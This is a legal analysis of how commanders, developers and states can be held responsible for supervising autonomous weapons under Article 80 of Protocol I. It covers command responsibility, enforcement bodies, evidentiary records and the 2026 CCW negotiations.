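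Technical ignorance is a poor excuse under either test. Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to learn what their weapons can and cannot do, and to question the information the weapons provide. Defects found in an exercise, or even described in the press, may be enough to put a commander on notice. But Buchan and Tsagourias would not blame a commander for failing to understand so much data that no reasonable officer could have read it in time.

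The superior must then have failed to take a necessary and reasonable measure. Courts have accepted training, orders aimed at a specific kind of crime, and obtaining reports on how operations were carried out. For autonomous weapons, Spadaro adds teaching operators how the system fails and how to switch it off. If a system keeps going wrong, the commander may have to take it out of service until it is fixed. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest warning the enemy when a cyber weapon is loose in its network and nobody can reach it. That would demand a lot of a commander in wartime, but it might be the only measure left.

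Judges do not expect a commander to take every conceivable measure. The ICC's appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops from a distance.

International courts have generally held superiors liable only if they had control when the crimes took place, so an officer who takes over a unit and ignores its earlier crimes is not liable for them. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with this case law and would require the new commander to deal with a weapon that has already struck unlawfully, and to stop one that a predecessor launched and that has not yet struck. The second duty is easier to reconcile with the cases, because the new commander is in charge when the harm occurs.

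Causation is the least settled element. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not require it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires the crimes to be "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control, but a failure to punish a strike afterwards cannot have caused it. The judges in the Bemba case disagreed about the test. The trial chamber thought it would be enough that the crimes would not have happened if the commander had acted properly. One of its judges accepted a high probability that they would not have happened, and two appeals judges saw no need for a causal link. Causation may be easier to prove with an autonomous weapon, because a commander can prevent a munition from attacking anyone by locking it in a store, while soldiers may ignore an order to stop.

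### When people misuse the weapon

Command responsibility applies as usual when human subordinates commit crimes with an autonomous weapon. Suppose an operator deletes a hospital from the list of excluded places and sends a munition to attack it, and the captain sees the change in the log beforehand but does nothing. The operator has committed a war crime, and the captain is liable for failing to prevent it. A major who learns of the attack only the next day must report it or start proceedings, and can be liable for covering it up. Spadaro would apply the same reasoning to the superiors of programmers and developers, provided that the subordinate has committed a crime.

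That condition often prevents a conviction. If an operator reasonably believed that the munition would attack only military trucks, the operator committed no crime, and neither did the superior who failed to prevent the strike. Spadaro argues that the first malfunction can change this, because it puts both on notice. If they keep using the weapon in the same way, the operator may have the required state of mind the next time, and the superior can be liable for failing to prevent the strike.

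This is a sensible way to connect supervision with criminal law, but it may not work at the ICC. After one wrong strike, the operator knows that another is possible, but not that it is virtually certain. The notice is enough to establish what the superior should have known, but not what the operator intended. The superior's liability, however, depends on the operator's crime. The argument is more useful in a court that accepts recklessness.

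Conviction also depends on records. If headquarters never collects reports of what its weapons hit, commanders may truthfully say that nobody warned them. A state that breaches Article 80 in this way makes its officers harder to convict, at least where the court requires actual notice. The ICC's "should have known" test limits this effect, since a commander who avoids such reports may have failed in a duty to seek them.

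### Developers and officials who approve weapons

An engineer may have more influence than any commander over what a munition attacks, but is harder to convict. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in mind, and concludes that they cannot in principle be responsible for war crimes when the system fails. Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers decide in part how the weapon will apply the law and react to its surroundings, and that this control continues while others use it. Bo would hold them responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime.

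Gaeta's objection is convincing for an engineer who finished work years before the war. It does not apply to one who writes updates during the fighting, perhaps after reading reports from the front. Timing also matters less if the charge is assistance, because people can assist a crime before it happens. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who aids a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. An engineer who adds a setting for hunting refugees, knowing that a particular general wants to use it for that, would be at serious risk of conviction. Selling a flawed image recogniser in good faith would not carry that risk, because the seller has no such purpose and the user may not have committed a crime.

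The engineer's distance from the strike also makes a case harder to prove. Testers, reviewers, purchasing officials, planners and an operator all come between the engineer's mistake and the strike, and any of them might have caught the mistake. The prosecutor has to show that the engineer's conduct still contributed to the crime, and that the engineer knew enough about how the weapon would later be used.

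Command responsibility rarely covers developers. Even Buchan and Tsagourias, who interpret the doctrine broadly, exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon, because these people do not control it in operations. Their exception is the rare programmer who makes the final programming decisions while the commander relies on them without question. The programmer and commander could then share control, and both could be liable.

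Gaeta also suggests that a serious failure to review a new weapon might be a crime if the duty of review in Article 36 were addressed to the individuals who study or acquire the weapon, as well as to states. Gaeta presents this as a hypothesis that needs more study. It faces the same difficulty as a prosecution under Article 80, because Article 36 applies only to states and defines no offence. National law is a more realistic basis for prosecution. A defence official who signs off a test that never took place may have committed forgery or neglect of duty, regardless of what the weapon later hits.

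### Who could be charged over the ambulance?

The four versions of the ambulance strike produce quite different lists of suspects.

If the brigade's map showed the hospital, investigators should look at the planners and the officer who approved the launch. If they saw the hospital marked there and accepted that ambulances might be hit, a court that punishes recklessness could convict them. The ICC would need proof that they meant to attack an ambulance or were virtually certain the munition would hit one. If they overlooked the hospital, they face discipline but probably not a war crimes trial. Their superior would be liable only if the planners had committed a crime that the superior could have stopped or failed to punish.

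If the munition's error rate was no higher than in testing, there is probably nobody to charge. The commander knew of a small risk, as every commander does, and did what was feasible to reduce it.

The theories lead to different results in the version with the untested update. The brigade commander knew nothing about the attacks on vans and has a good defence. An officer at headquarters read the reports and ignored them. On Spadaro's view, this officer is not liable as a superior, because no subordinate committed a crime. On Buchan and Tsagourias's view, the officer could be liable for the weapon's conduct, but only with effective control over its use, which a staff officer who merely files reports does not have. The prosecutor could instead try to charge the officer with carrying out the attack through the unsuspecting brigade. Article 25 allows this even if the people used are innocent,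 but the officer must still have the required intent. On these facts, a conviction at the ICC looks unlikely. The manufacturer's engineers are even less likely to be criminally liable unless they knew what the update would do.

If enemy soldiers took control of the munition and steered it into the ambulance, they are the obvious defendants. If they sent false signals, the prosecutor would have to prove that they meant to draw the munition onto a protected vehicle and not just away from their trucks. The brigade's commander should be safe from prosecution the first time this happens. A commander who has seen the trick work repeatedly and still launches near ambulances without changing anything could face a charge based on recklessness.

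### Is there a responsibility gap?

In several of these cases, people die and nobody is convicted. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn from their surroundings will make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users can foresee, so society must either accept that nobody is responsible or do without such machines. Human Rights Watch made the argument about weapons in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. Others, including the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, whom Spadaro cites, think the problem is exaggerated. On Gaeta's analysis, the user has carried out the attack even if the software chose the target, which removes one version of the problem but leaves the user's state of mind in doubt.

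Accidents without criminal fault are common in conventional war too. Neither the downing of Iran Air 655 nor the attack on the hospital in Kunduz led to a war crimes conviction. If a gunner with good information fires at a house and kills a family nobody knew was there, the lack of a conviction does not show a gap in the law, because criminal law punishes guilt and terrible things can happen without anyone being guilty. It would be wrong to demand a culprit for every mistaken strike just because software selected the target.

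But autonomous weapons change how often this happens and where the fault lies. Scharre, whose work Gaeta cites, warns that a whole fleet failing because of one shared software flaw could be catastrophic. Knowledge is also more scattered, because, as in the bus example, several people may each hold part of the information needed to prevent a strike, and engineers may hold some of it. Conventional attacks can go wrong this way too, but the person aiming the weapon usually has one more chance to notice.

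The gap therefore seems real but narrower than the term suggests. It consists mostly of serious carelessness spread over several people, which war crimes law punishes poorly whatever the weapon. Some scholars would extend command responsibility to cover it. Spadaro objects that this would punish people without sufficient guilt, and proposes instead to keep enough human control over the weapon that somebody is directly responsible. That would help where a person can judge the target in time. But an operator who is nominally in control could become a scapegoat if they have three seconds to decide and see only the software's conclusions.

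States could punish much of the remaining carelessness under their own military law, without calling it a war crime. They could make it an offence to field an autonomous weapon without the required tests, or to disregard reports that it is attacking the wrong targets. The headquarters officer who ignored the attacks on the vans could then be convicted even if the munition had never attacked the ambulance.

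## Who can hold a state to its duty, and with what evidence?

A government that ignored reports of wrong strikes has little reason to prosecute its own officers or publicise the failure, so other states, international investigators, courts or parliaments usually have to try to hold it to its duty. Most of them need the government's consent, its records or both.

### Claims between states

The state that suffered the strike can bring a claim directly, without anyone's consent. It can demand that the other side end the violation, promise not to repeat it and pay compensation, but it cannot order any of this. According to the ICRC's online casebook, this ordinary way of enforcing international law works badly in war because the two states have already failed to settle their differences peacefully and the injured one has few means of pressure left. The law also forbids most reprisals, because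 they hurt innocent people. Claims therefore tend to wait for a political settlement, which took more than seven years in the case of Iran Air 655.

The International Court of Justice can issue a binding judgment and order compensation, but only states can sue there, and both sides must have consented. Protocol I has no article that refers disputes to the Court, so consent must come from a special agreement, a clause in another treaty, or general declarations by both states accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The 1949 conference that adopted the Geneva Conventions recommended that states take their disputes to the Court. *Scrutiny*, a 1985 survey by Gasser, the head of the ICRC's legal division, found that only Pakistan had done so, after its 1971 war with India. The later case between Congo and Uganda shows how much the Court can do once both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

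A state with no victims of its own may also be able to sue. The ICRC suggests that every party to the Conventions might count as injured by a violation, though the International Law Commission defined an injured state more narrowly. Gasser left the question open. In 2022 the Court allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although the alleged victims were not Gambians. Similar reasoning could support a claim under Article 80, but the claimant would still need the other state's consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

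### Fact-finding and meetings of the parties

Article 90 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* provides for a fact-finding commission of 15 independent members. If two states have both declared in advance that they accept the commission's inquiries, either can request one into the other's conduct. Otherwise the accused side has to agree. Russia withdrew its declaration in 2019, so Ukraine cannot start an inquiry into a Russian drone strike without Russia's consent.

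A chamber of seven normally conducts the inquiry. It invites evidence from both sides, and may look for more and visit the site. The commission then reports the facts to the parties and can add recommendations. It cannot order compensation or, as Gasser points out, draw legal conclusions. It can publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to.

This procedure suits autonomous weapons poorly. The chamber must disclose all its evidence to both sides, so a state that submitted its weapon's target profile would show the enemy how to avoid or deceive the weapon. The commission can investigate only grave breaches and other serious violations, so it probably could not investigate a unit that used a munition without proper orders but harmed nobody. An older inquiry procedure in the Geneva Conventions covers any alleged violation, but the warring parties must agree on how to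 run it, and Gasser knew of no case in which they had agreed.

Article 7 of the Protocol allows any party to request a meeting on "general problems" in applying the treaties. A majority of the parties, 88 of 175, must approve. Gasser concludes that the meeting could not take up one state's violation, but that repeated breaches of the same article by several states might amount to a general problem. The parties could therefore discuss what records the users of autonomous weapons should keep, without accusing anyone, but Article 7 gives the meeting no power to require those records.

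### Pressure from outside the conflict

Other governments do not need a state's consent to protest, impose sanctions or stop supplying it with weapons. Under Article 89, the parties to the Protocol undertake to act against serious violations, jointly or individually, in cooperation with the United Nations. The ICRC acknowledges that some governments take sides for political reasons, that neutral ones are careful to protect their neutrality, and that economic sanctions often hurt civilians. An arms supplier probably has the most practical leverage, because it can withhold munitions and software updates until the buyer shows what earlier strikes hit.

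The treaties originally relied mainly on Protecting Powers for outside scrutiny. The ICRC counts only five armed conflicts since the Second World War in which states appointed them, and their role in those was limited. The ICRC does some of this work itself. Its delegates may visit prisoners of war and other protected people, but that right does not cover inspecting a drone unit's software. They raise any violations they find confidentially. The ICRC refuses to conduct formal inquiries because these would endanger its neutrality.

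United Nations investigators can publish their findings without the accused state's permission, as they did after the school strike in Minab, but they cannot force a government to answer their letters or open its files.

### Hanan v. Germany

Human rights courts accept complaints from individuals, who normally have to try the national courts first. The European Court of Human Rights can find a violation and award compensation, but only against states that have accepted the European Convention on Human Rights, which the United States and Israel have not. The complaint must also concern someone within the state's jurisdiction, which is often the hardest part to prove when an army strikes abroad.

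*Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) arose from an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 4 September 2009. Insurgents had hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in a river. A German colonel watched video from an aircraft and repeatedly asked an informant whether civilians were there, and the informant said there were only insurgents. Headquarters would send replacement aircraft only if troops were in contact with the enemy, so the colonel declared that they were, although they were not. The colonel also refused the pilots' suggestion to fly low and scatter the crowd. Two bombs killed an unknown number of people, including Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight.

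German prosecutors examined the video, the radio traffic, the rules of engagement and 164 folders from the defence ministry. They closed the case in April 2010 because they believed the colonel had expected to hit only insurgents. Hanan complained to the European Court that the investigation had been inadequate.

Germany argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. The judges agreed that opening an investigation did not by itself create jurisdiction over deaths in a military operation of this kind, partly because such a rule might discourage states from investigating. But they found that the Court had jurisdiction over Hanan's complaint because Germany had kept the exclusive right to prosecute its troops in Afghanistan and both international and German law obliged it to investigate a possible war crime. The Court had found a similar link a month earlier in a case about the 2008 war between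 Georgia and Russia, so the duty to investigate can also arise in a war between two states.

Hanan still lost, because the Court considered the investigation adequate. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls that part of the ruling unconvincing. The criticism has some basis, because the colonel had taken part in some of the early interviews about the strike. But the Court already knew who had ordered the strike and how the boys had died, and the prosecutors had extensive evidence of what the colonel believed. The Berlin human rights group ECCHR regretted parts of the outcome in its statement *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), but considered the duty to investigate significant for future operations abroad.

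The standards the Court applied would be demanding for an investigation into a strike by an autonomous weapon. Investigators must take reasonable steps to secure evidence, be independent of the people involved and, where necessary, examine how the army planned and controlled the operation. If a munition hits the wrong target, they should also examine its target profile, tests and any recent software update, because the operator may know very little about why the munition selected that target.

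The judgment gives the family no right to a prosecution, because the duty to investigate is an obligation of conduct. Hanan had complained only about the investigation, so the Court did not decide whether the strike itself violated the right to life. Investigators need the records to tell a malfunction from a reckless launch. Before anyone has read them, a government would therefore have a weak case for arguing that a malfunction is not a possible war crime and so triggers no duty under the law of war.

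### National courts

Hanan had first asked a German appeal court to order charges, but it rejected the request as inadmissible. The Federal Constitutional Court then found that the prosecutors had done enough. The ICRC notes that national courts can sometimes go further and declare a government policy contrary to the law of war, without the government's consent. But they can act only if national law gives them jurisdiction and the claimant has a right to sue.

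In many countries, a court can apply a treaty rule directly only if the rule is precise enough to decide a case. Other countries require parliament to turn the treaty into national law first. Article 80 is so general that a judge would find it difficult to apply directly. A claimant would have a stronger case under a national law that required a particular test or record.

Victims find it even harder to sue in their own country's courts. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that Italy had to grant Germany immunity from claims over the conduct of German forces in the Second World War. A foreign government can usually rely on the same immunity when its army launches an autonomous weapon in wartime.

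### The claims system for Ukraine

States can set up a special body for one war. The system for Ukraine is to have three parts, and only the first, the Register of Damage, is running. It collects claims and evidence from people, businesses and the Ukrainian state, but does not decide what anyone should receive. On 30 September 2026 it opened the last of its 43 categories of claim, which include deaths, lost homes and environmental damage.

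An international claims commission is supposed to hold Russia to account for its internationally wrongful acts in or against Ukraine since 24 February 2022. By 1 October 2026, 40 countries and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe convention that would establish the commission, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). The commission needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start work. About ten more countries had told Ukraine that they planned to ratify soon.

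The third part would be a compensation fund, which does not yet exist. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum on Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* states that Russia, not the commission's members, is expected to pay. The commission's ability to deliver meaningful reparation is therefore uncertain, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Designed for Justice, Dependent on Politics* (2026) says.

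The commission could still be easier for victims to use than a court. The invasion is a wrongful act, so a family may be able to claim for a drone strike without proving how the drone selected its target. But for the same reason, the commission might award compensation without examining how Russia supervised the drone. It also will not hear claims against Ukraine, whose drones are subject to Article 80 too.

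### Why Article 80 is hard to enforce on its own

A failure to instruct or supervise leaves little evidence outside the army. A strike on an ambulance leaves bodies, witnesses and wreckage, but if nobody tested an update and the munition happens to hit only military trucks, outsiders have no reason to ask about the test. Even if the law lets other states object before anyone is hurt, they would first have to learn of the failure.

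Protocol I creates no standing body to inspect orders, weapons reviews or test results. Article 84 requires the parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol, but it does not mention military orders or the results of weapons reviews. Most governments keep these secret, partly for good reasons, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness in a weapon's sensors.

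Secrecy can also keep evidence from a court. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a dispute over British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for its naval orders. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the Court did not treat the refusal as proof of what the orders contained. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court declined to make Serbia produce unedited records of its Supreme Defence Council. *Corfu Channel* does, however, let claimants rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state has exclusive control of the place where the events occurred. There is a strong argument for doing the same when a state has exclusive control of a weapon's data, but the Court has not yet had to decide the question.

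For now, a claimant will usually do best to start with an unlawful strike and use it to obtain evidence about instruction and supervision.

### Records that would show supervision

Six kinds of record would be especially useful to an investigator.

| Record | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation record | Who launched the weapon, when, where and with what settings | The unit and its headquarters |
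| Target profile | Whether the weapon would also attack objects that civilians use | The unit, the procurement office and often the manufacturer |
| Software version and change history | Whether anyone tested the version in use, and who approved the last change | The manufacturer and the procurement office |
| Sensor log | What the weapon detected and how closely it matched the profile | The weapon itself, or a ground station that received its data |
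| Abort decisions | Whether anyone tried to stop an attack, how quickly, and whether the weapon responded | The operator's station |
| Error reports | What the state knew about earlier mistakes | Headquarters and the manufacturer |

Comparing the dates on these records may reveal more than any single record does. In the version of the ambulance case with the untested update, the sensor log would show only that the munition mistook an ambulance for a truck. The error reports would show that headquarters already knew about the attacks on vans, and the activation record would show that the brigade later launched the same software version. Together, the three records would prove that the state had the information and did not act on it.

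To prove that it supervised its forces, a government needs evidence that it responded to problems, such as an amended order, a withdrawn signal library or a message that stopped further launches. A complete set of error reports that nobody read would count against it. A log with no abort decision is ambiguous, because the operator may have watched and decided not to intervene, or may not have been watching. The system should therefore record when an operator was on duty and what the screen displayed.

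The manufacturer may have information that the army lacks, such as the images used to train a recogniser, the results of failed tests or complaints from another country's armed forces. Article 80 does not bind the company, and the International Court of Justice cannot order it to produce documents. A state can obtain access by contract before it buys the weapon. If its investigators could not explain a wrong strike without the company's data, securing that access is arguably a necessary measure under Article 80. Another state's error reports would be the hardest information to obtain, because that state may forbid the company to share them.

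### Must anyone keep or disclose them?

The best argument for a duty to keep activation records and sensor logs comes from Article 80 of Protocol I, because a state can hardly supervise attacks by a weapon if it has no record of them. Article 87 supports this argument, since commanders must report breaches and need some way to discover them. However, no article of the Protocol mentions such records or logs, and Articles 80 and 87 do not specify which data to store or for how long.

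The duty to investigate fills only part of this gap. It requires the authorities to secure evidence once they learn of a death, but a weapon may have overwritten its log by then. At Kunduz, German soldiers reached the sandbank almost eleven hours after the bombs fell and found an altered site with no bodies. Data can disappear even faster, so the weapon should start storing it automatically at activation and, where the link allows, transmit the most important data before it destroys itself.

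The records may have to last for decades. The European Court ruled on the Kunduz strike more than eleven years after it happened, and the compensation case against Uganda ended in 2022 over conduct that began in 1998. The state should also keep a working copy of every software version it has used. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to repeat the weapon's calculation or test whether the same error would happen again.

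Victims have no general right to see this evidence. In *Hanan*, the European Court held that families must have enough access to protect their legitimate interests, but authorities need not automatically disclose sensitive material. German prosecutors issued a redacted version of their decision and granted Hanan's lawyer access to the file in September 2010, almost five months after closing the case.

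A state could let independent investigators with security clearance examine the full data and publish only their conclusions. It could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code calculated from the file, with an outside body at the time of the strike. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but it would later show whether anyone had altered them. It would not prove that the original log was accurate or complete.

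### Notifying legislatures

A parliament can question its own government without any other state's consent. After the Kunduz strike, a German parliamentary inquiry questioned the colonel, and prosecutors used its transcripts. But a parliament often learns of a failure only from the press, and even then the executive can be slow to provide documents, as members of Congress found after the Minab strike.

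*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes earlier notice for offensive cyber weapons that can act without human approval of each engagement. Within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon's use, the government would have to notify a legislative oversight committee with access to classified information. The notice would confirm that officials had completed an internal legal review and assessed proportionality, and would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in a closed session and publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues expect this questioning to discourage empty paperwork, because officials would find it harder to keep up a false story in person than to sign a form. They know of no direct test of that idea in classified oversight.

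The notice would not contain the underlying evidence, and the committee's finding would have no legal force. An executive could also avoid the duty if it applied only after officials had formally determined who was responsible for the weapon. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend linking the duty to the authorisation.

Existing law is the larger obstacle. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six countries and concluded that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Those committees could receive it only for covert action under intelligence law, not for ordinary military operations. The British and Australian committees have strong powers to obtain secrets, but their statutes generally exclude ongoing operations. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. India's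 defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings.

The United States already requires faster notice of some attacks. The defense secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations, mainly those to kill or capture particular individuals. Military cyber operations require only quarterly briefings. Malik and colleagues would require a separate notice for each deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon. They also suggest borrowing from Canadian law, which lets a minister delay a committee's review of an ongoing activity. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can proceed once the activity has ended.

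Their proposal would need changes to work for munitions that an army launches by the hundred, because a committee could not study a notice for every launch. The government could instead notify the committee when a weapon enters service, when an update changes how it selects targets, and when the armed forces first use it in a new kind of environment. The government would also have to send regular summaries of wrong strikes and the action taken, since a notice written at authorisation cannot show whether anyone supervised the weapon afterwards.

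## Would a new international instrument change the duty?

Article 80 does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search, when a government must test an update or which strikes it must investigate. Governments have discussed more specific rules for over a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to draft an instrument over the next two years, but they did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

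### A convention that works by consensus

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a short framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons or hazards, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each party chooses which protocols to accept. The 128 parties include the United States, Israel, India and Turkey, none of which has joined Protocol I. Article 80 therefore does not bind these four states, but a new CCW protocol could give them written duties if they ratified it.

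The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog summary of a Guardian report, notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The last such law was the 1996 protocol on landmines, because the 2003 protocol deals with clearing up munitions after a war.

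According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings on autonomous weapons that began in 2014 led to the creation of the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, two of which are close to the subject of Article 80. Under these, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and armed forces should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding. They are an annex to a report, as the group's chair recalled in a United Nations transcript from March 2026, and no state has signed or ratified them. They also do not specify what the people in the chain of command must order or check.

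In 2023, fourteen governments, most of them Latin American, proposed a binding sixth protocol (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2023). The parties did not agree to negotiate it. Instead they asked the CCW's expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025).

### The draft beside Article 80

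The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a single draft. The *Rolling text* of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December 2025, sets out the draft's clauses in five parts. The group revised the draft several times before adopting its report on 4 September 2026, so some of the clauses below changed or disappeared.

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Verb | Closest rule in Protocol I | Effect |
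|---|---|---|---|
| No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | "prohibited" | Article 51 | Restates it |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | "should" | Article 57 | Makes it more specific |
| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements | "should" | Article 57 | Makes it more specific |
| Use only against military objects | "should" | None | New |
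| No significant change to mission settings without human intervention | "should" | None in express terms | Largely new |
| Legal review of new weapons | "should" | Article 36 | Restates it in weaker words |
| Review of changes that significantly affect targeting | "should" | Article 36, on one reading | Makes it more specific |
| Realistic testing, and measures against automation bias | "should" | Article 80(1), by inference | Makes it more specific |
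| Guidance, instructions and training | "should" | Articles 80(2) and 83 | Adds detail in weaker words |
| Internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents | "must" | Articles 80(2) and 87 | Makes them more specific |

Delegations argued most about human control. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the chair later proposed changing to "control and human judgment". In the September debate, recorded in an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Israel welcomed the new order because the older phrase could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond. The ICRC said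 that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It described this as a consequence of existing rules, not a new standard.

The draft's limits on area and time would help an officer who has to write orders for a Harpy, but, as the ICRC pointed out, they set no maximum search area or period of operation. The ICRC added that armed forces already limit their weapons in these ways, and it therefore opposed treating the limits as optional. Canada did not think the measures were existing obligations, or that a state must apply them all together. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional. The reference to the number of engagements had also been removed by then, and the ICRC and others asked for it to be restored.

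The restriction to military objects would have made a greater difference. Read literally, it would rule out attacks on enemy soldiers, whom armed forces may target under existing law. The July 2026 draft omitted it, and the ICRC asked for a stricter version limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because police or criminals could acquire them too, and it proposed wording for that ban.

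The clause on modifications would help settle when a software update needs a new legal review, which Article 36 leaves open. Under the draft, states would review any modification that significantly alters how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects.

The draft covers instructions in more detail than Article 80 but with less force. It says that states "should" give commanders and operators guidance and training on what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected conditions of use, whereas Article 80 says that states "shall" give orders and instructions.

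The draft does not use the word "supervise". Its closest clause requires effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and responding to incidents that may involve violations. These mechanisms can start only after somebody notices an incident, so they might never start if the weapon's own log wrongly records a successful attack. Article 80, by contrast, requires a headquarters to check even if nobody has complained. The chair later shortened what was probably the incident clause so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs.

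Records are another weak point. According to the ICRC, the July draft required predictability, traceability and reliability, and also required that people be able to explain how the weapon works. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* on a January 2026 consultation mentions complaints that language on the first three was missing from the December text. Of the provisions in these texts, a duty of traceability would come closest to a duty to keep activation records and sensor logs.

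The clauses on accountability mostly repeat the guiding principles. One requires states to ensure individual accountability for the use of these weapons in accordance with their existing obligations. That clause would not create a new crime, so the officer who honestly believed the road was empty would be no easier to convict.

### The November 2026 mandate

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the expert group's report, ended on 21 November 2026. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

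Bot Mutiny quotes the mandate as asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The word "elaborate" is itself little sign of progress, since the parties had already asked the group in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The progress since 2023 is that the group has now been asked to write an instrument rather than just elements of one. Any of the 128 parties can still block the text or its legal form.

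The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), the News International article that carried the Reuters report, puts support for binding rules at around 100 states and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

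### Why governments disagree about a treaty

The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty with immediate prohibitions, according to Jurist. American delegations have argued for years that the law of war already provides a framework for autonomous weapons. Voluntary norms are easier to revise as the technology changes, and they can attract governments that would refuse a treaty. But a victim's state could not base a legal claim on the breach of a voluntary norm, and a government could drop the norm when a war made it inconvenient.

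Russia says existing law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said there was no convincing case for additional restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Russia is a party to Protocol I, so if existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, it must already give orders for its own autonomous weapons and supervise their use.

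Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol and wanted to negotiate it within a year. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. It also feared that states would otherwise develop many national interpretations, which could undermine the law. The differences between the American, British and Australian policies partly support that concern. But a treaty written in general phrases would not prevent the problem, because each government could interpret a term like "context-appropriate" for itself.

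The ICRC agrees with Russia that existing law applies but does not consider it sufficient. It wanted negotiations in 2027 based on the group's text, with its two additional restrictions. After the conference, it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want a treaty. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed to fast-moving military technology. In an August paper, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. The campaign criticised the November mandate for delaying a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

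Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They would have many votes in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution adopted by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, urged the expert group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations". But voting for the resolution did not commit a state to joining a treaty. Russia considers other forums counterproductive, and a treaty without the main military powers would not bind many of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons.

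### Could a new text weaken Article 80?

Suppose a treaty concluded in 2028 obliges states to instruct and train the operators of autonomous weapons. A government facing a claim over a strike in 2026 might argue that states would not have negotiated this duty if they had already owed it.

A new treaty requiring instructions for autonomous weapons would be weak evidence that no such duty exists now, because treaties often repeat existing duties. The ICRC considers paragraph 1 of Article 80 itself an example. The 1996 landmine protocol is a closer comparison. Its Article 14 obliges states to require that their armed forces issue relevant instructions and operating procedures, and that personnel receive suitable training. That obligation does not imply that armies were free to lay mines without any instructions before 1996.

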